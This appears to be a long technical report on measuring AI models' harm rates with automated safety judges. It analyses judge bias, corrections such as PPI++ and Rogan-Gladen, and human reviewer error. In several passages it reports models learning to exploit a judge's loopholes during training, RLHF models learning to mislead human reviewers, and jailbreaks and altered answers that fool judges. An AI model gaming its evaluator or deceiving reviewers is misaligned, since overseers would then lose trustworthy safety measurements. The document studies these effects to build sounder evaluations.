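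| Study | Human labels | Human harm rate | Judge's harm rate | Bias (points) | Bias with the same error rates at 5% harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* | 200 | 56.0% | 50.0% | −6.0 | +0.5 |
| *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* | 300 | 45.3% | 50.0% | +4.7 | Unknown |
| *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* | 185 | 8.1% | 10.8% | +2.7 | +3.0 |
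| *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* | 5,000 | 2.9% | 6.1% | +3.1 | +2.0 |

(The harm rates in the third row are inferred from the paper's agreement statistics, which imply 15 harmful answers.)

All four biases are larger than 2.0 points, although the third could be chance, since its 95% interval runs from about −0.1 to +5.5. They also differ in direction. The first row shows how misleading it can be to carry a bias from one harm rate to another. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* concludes that its harm rates are mild underestimates for every training method. With the error rates in its check, that would stop being true for any method that brought the harm rate below about 9%, because false alarms would then outnumber misses. (The check found only one false alarm, so the exact crossing point is very uncertain.)

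Some judges are much further off. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) uses a panel of judges that misses 16.4% of hazardous answers and flags 37.9% of safe ones. Its designers tuned the panel to miss little harm and accepted more false alarms in return. At a 5% harm rate, the panel would overstate the rate by about 35 percentage points. The benchmark therefore compares each system with a fixed reference system, so that errors common to both largely cancel. According to its documentation, however, the errors may vary by attack, hazard and system. For them to cancel to within 2 points at a 5% harm rate, the panel's false positive rates on the two systems could differ by at most about 2.1 points.

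### Changes in writing style

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested whether a judge's errors depend on how an answer is written. They had a language model rewrite 50 harmful and 50 safe answers from an existing human-labelled set as bullet points, as news and as stories. A person then labelled the rewritten answers without seeing the original labels. The new labels matched the original ones 99–100% of the time, so the rewriting had changed the answers' style without changing whether they were harmful.

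The HarmBench classifier, an open safety judge, had the largest change in false negative rate: it missed 12% of the original harmful answers and 36% of the stories. The table shows how much the changes in each judge's two error rates would change its bias at a 5% harm rate.

| Judge | Bullet points | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | −5.8 | −2.5 | −8.8 |
| ShieldGemma | +0.1 | −2.0 | −6.7 |
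| LLaMA Guard 3 | +0.1 | +3.8 | +5.8 |
| WildGuard | −1.9 | −1.9 | −6.2 |

The story style shifted every judge's bias by more than 5 points, though not all in the same direction. The HarmBench classifier's bias shifted by 8.8 points, of which only 1.2 came from the 24-point rise in its rate of missed harm. The rest came from a fall in its false positive rate from 22% to 14%. The paper discusses this fall less, but it affects bias far more when harm is rare.

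However, that fall is a net change of four answers out of 50. Changing the verdict on one safe answer moves the false positive rate by 2 points and the bias by 1.9 points, so the experiment can barely detect a shift as small as the break-even bound. The safe answers were also hard cases, and these judges wrongly flagged 10–22% of them. The judge in the running example flags only 0.5% of safe answers, so its false positive rate can fall by at most 0.5 points. A 24-point rise in missed harm would still move its bias from −1.5 to −2.7 points.

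Eiras and colleagues also found that answers deliberately altered to mislead a judge could make some judges miss every harmful answer.

### Changes of attack, model and topic

Safety evaluators often use *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The resulting answers can be unlike the ones on which a developer validated the judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined this by giving 100 harmful requests to four open models, both directly and through four automated attacks, and collecting 6,642 human labels. It compared the labels with the verdicts of four safety judges on a subset of 2,746 answers, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers for each combination of model and attack.

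Accuracy varied with the model and attack, and was often close to the 50% expected from guessing. On answers to direct requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Changing a judge's threshold would not have helped much. On the Llama model's answers, another judge, JailJudge, scored a random harmful answer above a random harmless one 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

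These figures overstate how badly judges do on ordinary output. To save effort, the researchers had people label only answers that a fifth judge had already flagged. This removed the easy refusals that make up most of a model's responses to harmful requests, and a judge that flagged every remaining answer would score exactly 50%. The figures also can't be converted into harm-rate bias, because nobody labelled the answers that the fifth judge passed. The study is good evidence that judges' accuracy on difficult answers varies with the model and the attack, but weak evidence about the size of the resulting bias.

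The paper reports that the fifth judge flagged 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless answers. The percentages printed beside these counts appear to be swapped. If the counts are right, 78% of the judge's flags were false alarms. At the running example's flag rate of 3.5%, that share would mean 2.7 points of false alarms, which would exceed the break-even bound unless missed harm offset them.

A change in topic can reverse the direction of the bias. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, violence accounted for 118 of the grader's 233 false alarms, and sexual content accounted for 34 of its 76 misses. If a new model produced less violent text and more sexual text, the same grader could go from over-reporting harm to under-reporting it. Disagreement with human labels also varies by language. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), human and judge labels differed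 by more than 5% in 6 of 10 languages. The differences were largest for privacy in English and for jailbreaks in the other languages where jailbreaks were tested.

A separate bound for each topic requires error rates for each topic. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) provides a preliminary breakdown, with confidence intervals for its judge's false positive and false negative rates by harm domain and by model. The format is worth copying, but the 600 human labels are split across domains and models, so each rate is estimated from only a fraction of them.

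### From one version of an agent to the next

The most detailed evidence about new versions comes from software agents, where tests can show whether the agent completed its task. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, a preprint by Jiapeng Li, studied 35 coding agents on 250 real software issues from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. Three language-model judges read each proposed fix without seeing the test results. Li chose 20 pairs of successive agent versions in advance and compared the improvement measured by the judges with the improvement measured by the tests.

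The difference between those two improvements equals the change in the judge's bias from the old version to the new one. Across the 60 combinations of judge and version pair, this change averaged 3.8 points in absolute value, with a maximum of 11.6. Some of this is due to chance, because with 250 issues each change has a standard error of roughly 3 points. But chance would average out across pairs, and the judges overstated the newer version's improvement by an average of 2.8 points (95% interval 1.6 to 4.2).

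After adjusting for the issue, the judges accepted failed fixes from the stronger half of the agents 21–26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half. Li found the same pattern in eight configurations of another coding agent, OpenHands, on the same issues. Some of the "failed" fixes may have been correct, because the tests are imperfect. When GPT-5.5 reviewed a sample of failed fixes that most judges had accepted, it judged 23% of them correct, but this share was no higher for stronger agents.

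Accepting a failed fix corresponds to missing a harmful answer. If a safety judge's miss rate were 21–26 percentage points higher on a stronger model's harmful answers, its bias at a 5% harm rate would shift by 1.1 to 1.3 points. This is less than the 3.8 points for coding because harmful answers are much rarer than failed fixes. The judge's bias in the running example would still go from −1.5 to about −2.7 points.

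An agent's habits can have the same effect as its ability. Li also studied customer-service conversations from τ-bench, a benchmark that scores an agent by the final state of a database. On the retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 9 points less often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the judge GPT-6 Sol rated GPT-4o 17.8 points better. Claude often sent a message and used a tool in the same turn, which the written policy forbade but which did not affect the benchmark's score. When the judge rejected successful conversations, it cited this rule almost a third of the time for Claude and never for GPT-4o.

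Even a good judge can get the direction of a small change wrong. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, considers a judge that correctly labels 90% of good answers and 95% of bad ones. A new version gives good answers 65% of the time, 2 points more often than the old one. If the judge correctly labels only 87% of the new version's good answers, the measured rate falls by 0.25 points instead of rising. The bias has shifted by 2.25 points between versions, more than the break-even bound.

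### The same judge with a different mix of answers

A judge's overall error rates can change when the mix of answers changes, even if its error rates on each kind of answer stay the same. Suppose the judge in the running example misses 20% of short harmful answers and 70% of long ones. If 60% of a model's harmful answers are short, the judge misses 40% overall. If only 20% of a new model's harmful answers are short, the judge misses 60%. At a true harm rate of 5%, the judge's bias goes from −1.5 to −2.5 points.

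*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) derives the error from correcting one agent's score with error rates averaged over other agents' work. The paper takes its motivating figures from an earlier analysis of web agents, without rerunning it. Three judges recognised 84–88% of successes in the shortest third of the agents' records but only 18–48% in the longest third. Correcting each agent's score with error rates from the other agents gave biases from +9.7 to −18.6 points.

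Their own test used partly simulated data for four agents. Correcting with a single pair of error rates gave a bias of up to 24.5 points, and the nominal 95% intervals contained the true success rate 1.6% of the time. This method never ranked the four agents correctly in 250 runs. Using a random sample of human labels from each agent, much as in PPI, kept the bias below 0.3 points, and the intervals contained the true rate about 94–95% of the time.

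An evaluator could instead measure the judge's error rates separately for each kind of answer, but this takes many labels. Ameur and colleagues divided records into 48 groups by length, type of task and use of tools, and required at least five labelled successes and five labelled failures in a group. With 600 labels, the qualifying groups covered only 21% of a new agent's records on average. With 4,800 labels they covered 80%, and the average error was still 7.7 points. Labelling a random 12% of the new agent's own records reduced the error to about 2 points.

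### Why shared calibration magnifies the error

Reusing a judge's error rates from one model to correct its results on another is called transported or shared calibration. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* shows why it is so sensitive to small changes. Let J now stand for the judge's true positive rate minus its false positive rate, the gap that the Rogan-Gladen correction divides by. One extra point of harm raises the flag rate by only J points, so converting a difference in flag rates into a difference in harm requires dividing by J. The division also magnifies any difference that comes from the judge:

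error of the corrected rate = [(1 − τ) × change in false positive rate − τ × change in false negative rate] / J.

Suppose two models both have a true harm rate of 5%. The running example's judge misses 40% of the first model's harmful answers and 60% of the second's, and flags 0.5% of safe answers from each. It therefore flags 3.5% of the first model's answers and 2.5% of the second's, so the second model wrongly looks 1 point safer. Correcting both rates with the first model's error rates gives 5.0% and 3.3%. The false difference grows to 1.7 points because the correction divides it by J, which is 0.595. With a weaker judge whose J was 0.2, a false difference of 1 point would become 5 points.

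Any method that uses only the new model's flag rate and the old model's labels has this problem. PPI++ normally chooses its weight to reduce variance, which gives 0.83 in the running example. To be unbiased for a new model with a different harm rate, it would need a weight of 1/J, or 1.68, which would make it identical to Rogan-Gladen.

Shared calibration gave the right answer in the earlier example of the safer model with a 1% harm rate because the judge's error rates had not changed. When two models have similar true harm rates, even a small change in the judge's error rates can affect the measured difference more than the true difference does.

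*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* gives an example with real data from the biology questions in the MMLU-Pro knowledge test. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Two judges read the models' reasoning, and for each judge J was much higher on Qwen's answers (0.38 and 0.53) than on Gemma's (0.09 and 0.18). The raw results put Gemma 12.7 and 11.5 points behind Qwen. Correcting them with labels for Qwen alone widened the gap to 33.0 and 21.8 points. PPI++ with labels for both models correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 points instead of 4.8.

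Finding no significant difference in J is not enough to justify sharing calibration between models. On the mathematics questions, the 95% intervals for the difference in J included zero for both judges, and the two models were almost equally accurate. Shared calibration still put Gemma 8.9 and 5.7 points behind the other model, with intervals that excluded the true difference.

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* measured the same effect on three sets of tasks.

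| Tasks | Average error, raw judge (points) | Average error, transported calibration (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Coding (SWE-bench Verified) | 3.8 | 19.5 |
| Web tasks (AgentRewardBench) | 4.3 | 6.7 |
| Customer service (τ-bench), airline | About 7 | 28 |
| Customer service (τ-bench), retail | About 11 | 46 |

(The raw τ-bench figures are calculated from the reported ratios.) On the coding tasks, the correction made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse. The judges' J was only 0.19–0.38, so the correction multiplied errors by roughly 3 to 5. It also multiplied sampling noise, but that was not the main cause of the larger errors. For a simulated judge whose error rates were the same for every agent, the correction increased the average error by a factor of 1.7, compared with 5.2 for the real judges.

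These judges were much worse at separating successes from failures than the one in the running example, so 19.5 points is not a realistic forecast for a good safety judge. When setting a bias bound, an evaluator should not assume that correcting the judge with old error rates leaves only a small bias. If the raw bias could shift by 1.2 points between models, the corrected estimate could be off by 1.2/0.595, or 2.0 points, which equals the break-even bound.

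### Judges that stayed stable

Some judges are at least partly consistent. LLaMA Guard 3 missed 2–4% of harmful answers in every style that Eiras and colleagues tested, and only its false positive rate changed. On the web tasks, the 15 evaluators in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* had similar error rates for GPT-4o's work and other agents' work on the same tasks. Only 1 of 30 differences was statistically significant.

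*Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* reports the most encouraging check of a safety judge. The judge agreed with people on 178 of 185 answers across 36 combinations of model and configuration. But each combination contributed only five or six answers, too few to show that the bias was the same in all of them. At that rate of disagreement, ruling out a bias of more than 2 percentage points in one combination would take about 360 human labels, even if false alarms and misses cancelled out. Covering all 36 would take about 13,000. An evaluator who had 360 labels for a new model could use PPI++ and would hardly need the bound.

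Panels of judges are stable only when their members err in different ways. On the customer-service tasks, some judges favoured one agent and some the other. Requiring at least three of four judges to accept a conversation reduced the comparison error to 2.7 points for airline tasks and 0.5 for retail. On the coding tasks, the judges erred in the same direction, and a majority vote had an average error of 4.3 points, slightly worse than the 3.8 for single judges.

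### Models trained or selected against the judge

Past validation is least reliable when the developer has used the same judge to improve the model. Even using the judge only to choose between finished models can make its bias worse. Suppose a developer has 20 candidates, all with a true harm rate of 5%, and releases the one that the judge flags least. If the judge misses 40% of harmful answers on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points between candidates, it will typically miss about 59% of the chosen model's harmful answers. Its bias will be about −2.5 points instead of −1.5.

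The selection also breaks the earlier guarantee that a bound taken from 19 similar models fails only 5% of the time. If a developer has 20 candidates with equal true harm rates, it releases the one whose harm the judge under-reports most. The worst under-reporting among all 39 models belongs to a candidate with probability 20/39, so a bound set at the previous maximum fails about 51% of the time. In practice the candidates' true harm rates also differ, so the developer's choice partly reflects real safety and the problem is less severe.

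Training against the judge can do more damage. Of the running example's 5 points of harm, the judge catches 3 and misses 2. Suppose training removes 90% of the harm the judge catches and none of the harm it misses. The true harm rate falls to 2.3% and the flag rate to 0.8%. The bias is still −1.5 points, so a bound on it in percentage points would still hold, but the judge now misses 87% of the remaining harm. Correcting the flag rate with the old error rates would give an estimated harm rate of 0.5%. If half of the removed harm instead changed into forms the judge misses, the true rate would be 3.65%, the flag rate would still be 0.8%, and the bias would be about −2.9 points.

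Experiments show that models can learn to exploit a judge in this way. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) trained models on problems with known answers, using a judge's verdicts as the only reward. Every 10 steps, the researchers measured how much the rate of wrong answers accepted by the judge had risen since before training. In one test with a deliberately weakened judge, the model began to exploit the weakness at step 150, so a check early in training could easily have missed the problem. But in another run against the weakened judge, a model that the researchers had not primed gave answers of the exploitable kind only 5 times in 76,800 samples and never learned to use them.

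*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compared the judge used in training with a much larger reference judge. When the training judge did not reason before answering, its scores for the trained model kept rising while the reference judge's scores fell to a very low level. The reference scores also fell when the training judge reasoned first, but less severely. Neither experiment measured harm rates, so they show the direction of the risk for a safety judge but not its size.

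Developers of safety training face this problem too. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* used the same judge to clean its training data and to score the resulting models. Its human check rightly included answers from the trained models. But the check found 13 misses across three versions of each model, too few to show whether training made the remaining harm harder to detect.

Selecting answers that the judge flags pushes the bias the other way, toward overstating harm. One attack in *A Coin Flip for Safety* makes many attempts and keeps the answer that a judge rates most harmful, so it also selects for the judge's false alarms. In one comparison, this attack had the highest success rate according to the judge and the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

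A developer can reserve a second judge for the final evaluation and keep it out of training and selection. This helps if the two judges have different weaknesses, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that difficult answers tend to mislead several judges at once. Three of the judges tested were right only 17–30% of the time on answers that all the other judges got wrong, compared with 51–59% overall. The second judge therefore also needs to be checked against human labels of the final model's answers.

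## When the human-only estimate is not a sound reference

Every calculation so far assumes that reviewers label answers correctly, that the labelled answers are a random sample, and that the human-only estimate roughly follows a bell curve. The bell curve is a fair approximation in the running example because 20 of the 400 answers are harmful, but it fails when harm is rare. Mislabelled answers and non-random samples are harder to deal with because the errors they cause do not shrink as the sample grows. The harm-rate figures below are again new calculations.

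### When reviewers find no harm

Suppose reviewers read 400 answers from a much safer model and find none harmful. The usual formula gives a standard error of zero, so the 95% interval runs from 0% to 0%. Relative bias is undefined because it divides by that standard error.

Putting σ₀ = 0 into the earlier formulas anyway is dangerous because the upper bound on the harm rate becomes 0%, so the model seems to pass any limit however biased the judge is. The variance ratio γ is then zero, so the precision-weighted estimate gives the judge no weight and equals 0%. A bias bound of b human standard errors is also zero points, whatever the value of b.

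The corrections that need no bound have the same problem. PPI++ also gives 0% with no uncertainty, because the human labels are all the same and so their covariance with the judge's labels is zero. The test that Feng and colleagues propose can't be run at all, because it estimates the judge's miss rate only from answers that reviewers call harmful, and there are none here.

An empty sample does contain information. If the true harm rate were 1%, 400 random answers would contain no harmful ones with probability 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or 1.8%. The rate at which that probability is 5% is

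1 − 0.05^(1/400) = 0.75%,

which is an exact one-sided 95% upper bound. A common shortcut, the *rule of three*, divides 3 by the number of labels. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with the classic warning, in 1983, that seeing no events does not mean there is no risk. *SignalCount* (2026), which describes a system for estimating how many records match a description, uses a similar rule. For an empty sample, it reports the rate that would still have a 10% chance of producing one, but never less than 1%.

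The normal approximation also gives an upper bound that is too low when reviewers find some harm. If 20 of 400 answers are harmful, the normal upper bound is 6.8%. The exact binomial bound is 7.2%, the harm rate at which a sample of 400 would have only a 5% chance of containing 20 or fewer harmful answers. With a release limit of 7%, the model would pass under the normal bound but fail under the exact one.

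The normal upper bound errs on the unsafe side because a sample with unusually few harmful answers makes both the estimate and its standard error too small. With 400 labels and a true harm rate of 1%, the bound falls below the true rate 9% of the time instead of 5%.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested intervals for a single pass rate in simulations with small samples and true rates from 2% to 98%. The normal interval covered the true rate 82.6% of the time on average, but only 16.6% in the worst case. The exact interval averaged 97.6% coverage and never fell below 95%. The Wilson interval, which calculates the standard error at each candidate rate instead of at the observed one, averaged 95.3%, with a worst case of 90.8%. Arawjo recommends Wilson, but an evaluator who must not pass an unsafe model has good reason to prefer the exact interval.

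### What the judge can add when harm is rare

A bias bound in percentage points still makes sense when reviewers find no harm. The evaluator can add it to the judge's upper bound, but false alarms raise that upper bound, so the method can help only a little. On a model with a true harm rate of 0.2%, the running example's judge flags about 0.65% of answers, and its upper bound is 0.71% before any allowance for bias. To improve on the 0.75% upper bound from a human sample with no harmful answers, the evaluator would have to bound the judge's under-reporting at less than 0.04 percentage points.

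Another option is to have people label a larger share of the answers the judge flags than of the rest. Each label must then be weighted by the inverse of its answer's probability of selection, so those probabilities must be known. If reviewers label one in 42 flagged answers and one in 105 unflagged ones, each flagged answer they label gets a weight of 42 and each unflagged one a weight of 105.

For the model with a 0.2% harm rate, the best split of 400 labels is about 33 flagged answers and 367 unflagged ones. Reviewers would then find about six harmful answers on average, compared with fewer than one in a simple random sample. The standard error would be 0.15 points, compared with 0.21 for PPI++. Matching that with PPI++ would take nearly twice as many labels.

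In the running example, with a 5% harm rate, the same split reduces the standard error only from 0.78 to 0.75 points. Dividing the labels equally between flagged and unflagged answers would raise it to 0.98, because most of the uncertainty is about the harm the judge misses.

This is also why oversampling isn't enough to prove that a model is safe. The 367 unflagged answers from the safer model would contain no harmful ones about three times in four. The rule of three would then give an upper bound of 0.8% on the harm rate among unflagged answers, slightly worse than the bound from 400 random labels. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026), which uses machine predictions to choose what people label, reports severe undercoverage on one dataset and attributes it to the difficulty of rare events with a limited labelling budget.

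Without an assumption about how much harm the judge misses, only more labels can lower the upper bound. Showing that a harm rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 randomly sampled answers, all of them safe.

### Corrections with very few labels

The guarantee that PPI++ is at least as precise as human labels alone holds only in large samples. In small ones, errors in the estimated weight add noise. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, calculated this cost exactly. For normally distributed data and n human labels, PPI++ improves on the human-only estimate only if the correlation between human and judge labels exceeds

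1 / √(n − 2).

That is 0.24 with 20 labels and 0.05 with 400, so the cost is negligible in the running example.

A more serious problem is that the usual intervals ignore the uncertainty in the weight. Mani and colleagues found that, with 20 labels on protein data with a correlation of 0.81, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 87% of the time.

Estimating the weight from the same labels can also bias the result. When the labelled sample contains unusually many flagged answers, the correction lowers the harm rate, and the estimated weight tends to be too high, so the correction lowers it too much. When the sample contains unusually few, the correction raises the harm rate, but the weight tends to be too low, so the correction raises it too little. In the running example, Mani and colleagues' formula gives a bias of about −0.2 points, a quarter of the standard error, which makes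 the model look safer than it is.

They remove this bias by splitting the labels in half, using each half to choose the weight for the other, and averaging the results. For yes-or-no flags, a simpler method is to average the harmful shares of flagged and unflagged answers in the human sample (86% and 2%) in proportion to the sizes of those groups in the judge's large sample.

In *Regression for the Mean*, Eyre and Madras (2024) tested PPI++ by estimating how often language models refuse requests, using more than 50,000 human-labelled answers. They repeatedly drew a small labelled sample and 1,000 answers without human labels. Compared with using human labels alone, PPI++ reduced the average error by about 30% for one group of answers and increased it by up to 20% for another.

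Eyre and Madras suspect that PPI++ did badly when the automated labels varied little. The weight divides a covariance by the variance of those labels, so a small variance magnifies any error in the covariance. Rare flags vary little. The variance of the judge's flags is 0.034 in the running example and 0.006 for the model with a 0.2% harm rate. Adding a constant to the denominator, as in ridge regression, makes the weight smaller and more stable. In the cases where PPI++ did worse than human labels alone, this change made it about 10% better than them.

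Arawjo's software package, evalstats, adjusts the weight in a similar way and widens the interval to allow for uncertainty in the weight. It reports no corrected results when there are fewer than 15 human labels, and Arawjo advises using at least 30. In simulations with random labelling, nine corrected tests had average false-positive rates of 4.4–5.3% against a target of 5%, but the rate reached 12.5% in the worst scenario.

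These minimums do not carry over to rare harms. The simulations behind those rates used continuous scores and five-point ratings, and the study's separate yes-or-no tests used rates near 50%. At a harm rate of 5%, a random sample of 15 answers has a 46% chance of containing no harmful ones, and a sample of 30 has a 21% chance. In 40% of samples of 30, no answer would be both harmful and flagged, so the judge would appear useless. An evaluator should therefore check how many harmful answers the sample contains as well as its size.

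### When reviewers disagree or make mistakes

The definition of the true harm rate assumes every answer has a correct label. Suppose three reviewers each read the same 400 answers. All three call 12 of them harmful, exactly two call another 8 harmful, and only one calls another 16 harmful. The harm rate is 3% if a harmful label requires all three reviewers, 5% if it requires a majority, and 9% if it requires only one.

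If these reviewers disagree about what counts as harmful, the evaluator has to choose a rule before seeing the results, and bias correction is no substitute for that choice. Arawjo notes that PPI can use labels averaged across several people but "cannot manufacture agreement where none exists".

Reviewers also make plain mistakes, and their bias follows the same formula as the judge's. If each reviewer misses 20% of harmful answers and flags 1% of safe ones, the two kinds of mistake almost cancel at a true harm rate of 5%, leaving a bias of −0.05 percentage points. At a true rate of 0.2%, false alarms far outnumber missed harms, and the reviewers would report a rate of about 1.2%.

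If three such reviewers made independent mistakes, taking their majority vote would nearly eliminate the bias at a true rate of 0.2%. At a true rate of 5%, it would worsen the bias to −0.5 points, because voting removes almost all the false alarms but only about half the misses.

Reviewers' mistakes are often correlated, especially on technical content. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked ten experienced student programmers to decide within ten minutes whether model-written programs were correct. The programmers' verdicts had a correlation of 0.63 with one another but only 0.49 with the results of a full set of tests. High agreement between reviewers can therefore reflect shared mistakes.

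Wen and colleagues mainly wanted to test reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. They compared two small models before and after this training, which used a reward that imitated human judgment. One model wrote programs, and the other answered questions about long passages. The table shows how often people accepted wrong answers, which the paper calls false positives. In a safety evaluation, the equivalent is missing a harmful answer, which is a false negative.

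| Task and training reward | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Questions, reward specific to the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |

After training, the models were hardly more accurate, but people approved their answers more often. Reviewers spent slightly longer on programs written after training, so they were not trying less hard. Those programs were harder to read and more often passed the simple tests that reviewers wrote.

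These figures show that human error rates can change from one model to the next. They are not estimates of how much harm safety reviewers miss, because the models were small, the time limits were short, and the tasks did not involve harmful content. If reviewers did miss harm at the rates measured on the programming tasks, a model with a true harm rate of 5% both before and after the training would appear to have a rate of about 3.5% before it and 2.6% after it.

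None of the earlier corrections would detect this, because they all compare the judge with the reviewers. PPI would correct the judge towards the reviewers' mistakes, and a judge that caught harm the reviewers missed would appear to raise false alarms.

### A second bound for human bias

The evaluator can allow for mistaken labels with a second bound. Let B_H be the largest plausible human bias, in percentage points and in either direction. Suppose the evidence about the judge comes from comparing it with reviewers, as it usually does. The judge's bias is then the human bias plus whatever separates the judge from the reviewers, and

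bias of the combined estimate = human bias + [γ/(1 + γ)] × (judge's expected flag rate − reviewers' expected harm rate).

The combined estimate carries the full human bias, even though the human sample gets only 0.7% of the weight. If the judge's bias is bounded at 1.09 points relative to the reviewers, the honest interval extends 1.23 points on each side. Allowing for half a point of human bias widens this to 1.73 points. The human bias would matter much less if the judge bound came from answers with independently known labels.

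The same allowance applies to PPI++. The table shows how far its 95% interval extends on each side as people label more answers, with the judge's sample fixed at 40,000.

| Human labels | No human bias | Human bias of up to 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1.52 | 1.79 |
| 1,600 | 0.77 | 1.15 |
| 6,400 | 0.40 | 0.84 |

More labels reduce the random error but not the half-point of bias, so the interval can never extend less than 0.5 points.

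A limit on the share of harmful answers that reviewers miss is easier to interpret for a release decision. The evaluator divides the upper bound by one minus that limit, as with the judge's misses. If reviewers may miss 30% of harmful answers, the PPI++ upper bound in the running example rises from 6.3% to about 9%.

An evaluator could instead measure the human bias by asking experts to relabel a random subset without time pressure. Arawjo points out that PPI works for any noisy labels, including those of crowdworkers, if trusted experts rate a random sample. The corrected human estimate would be less precise, however. If experts relabelled 100 of the 400 answers and their labels had a correlation of 0.85 with the reviewers', its standard error would be about 1.5 points instead of 1.09.

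### When reviewers see only selected answers

Organisations often have people review only the answers that a judge flags or users report. Suppose reviewers check all 1,400 flagged answers in the running example and confirm that 1,200 are harmful. Then at least 3.0% of the 40,000 answers are harmful, but the review gives no useful upper limit, because nobody has read the other 38,600.

Mixing flagged and random answers also causes errors if the evaluator ignores how people chose them. If half of the 400 labelled answers were flagged, compared with only 3.5% of the model's output, plain PPI would greatly overstate how much the judge over-reports and would estimate the harm rate at −2.6%. Weighting the two groups by their true shares brings the estimate back to 5.0%.

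That correction needs known selection probabilities, which user reports and escalations rarely provide. More labels do not reduce the resulting uncertainty, but the evaluator can assume a bound on the selection effect. If harmful answers are k times as likely as safe ones to reach reviewers, the odds of harm in the sample are k times the true odds. A sample with 5% harmful answers then implies a true rate of 2.6% if k is 2 and 9.5% if k is one half. For the true rate to exceed a 6.5% limit, harmful answers would only have to be about 24% less likely than safe ones to reach reviewers.

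Arawjo also simulated labelling that favoured suspicious or borderline items. The corrected tests still had average false-positive rates of 4.7–6.3%, but the rate reached 59% in the worst scenario. These tests compare groups, so a selection effect that is the same in each group can cancel out, which cannot happen when an evaluator estimates one model's harm rate. The evalstats package warns the user if labelled items look different from the rest, but it cannot detect every kind of selection. For example, the judge's flag rate might look normal if reviewers' samples left out harmful answers that the judge also missed.

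An evaluator who has only reviewed flagged answers can get an upper bound by adding a random sample of unflagged ones. If reviewers found 6 harmful answers among 300 unflagged ones, the estimated overall harm rate would be 4.9%, with an upper bound of about 6.8%. But this would take 1,700 reviews in total, and reviewing a random sample of 1,700 from all answers instead would give a PPI++ upper bound of about 5.6%.
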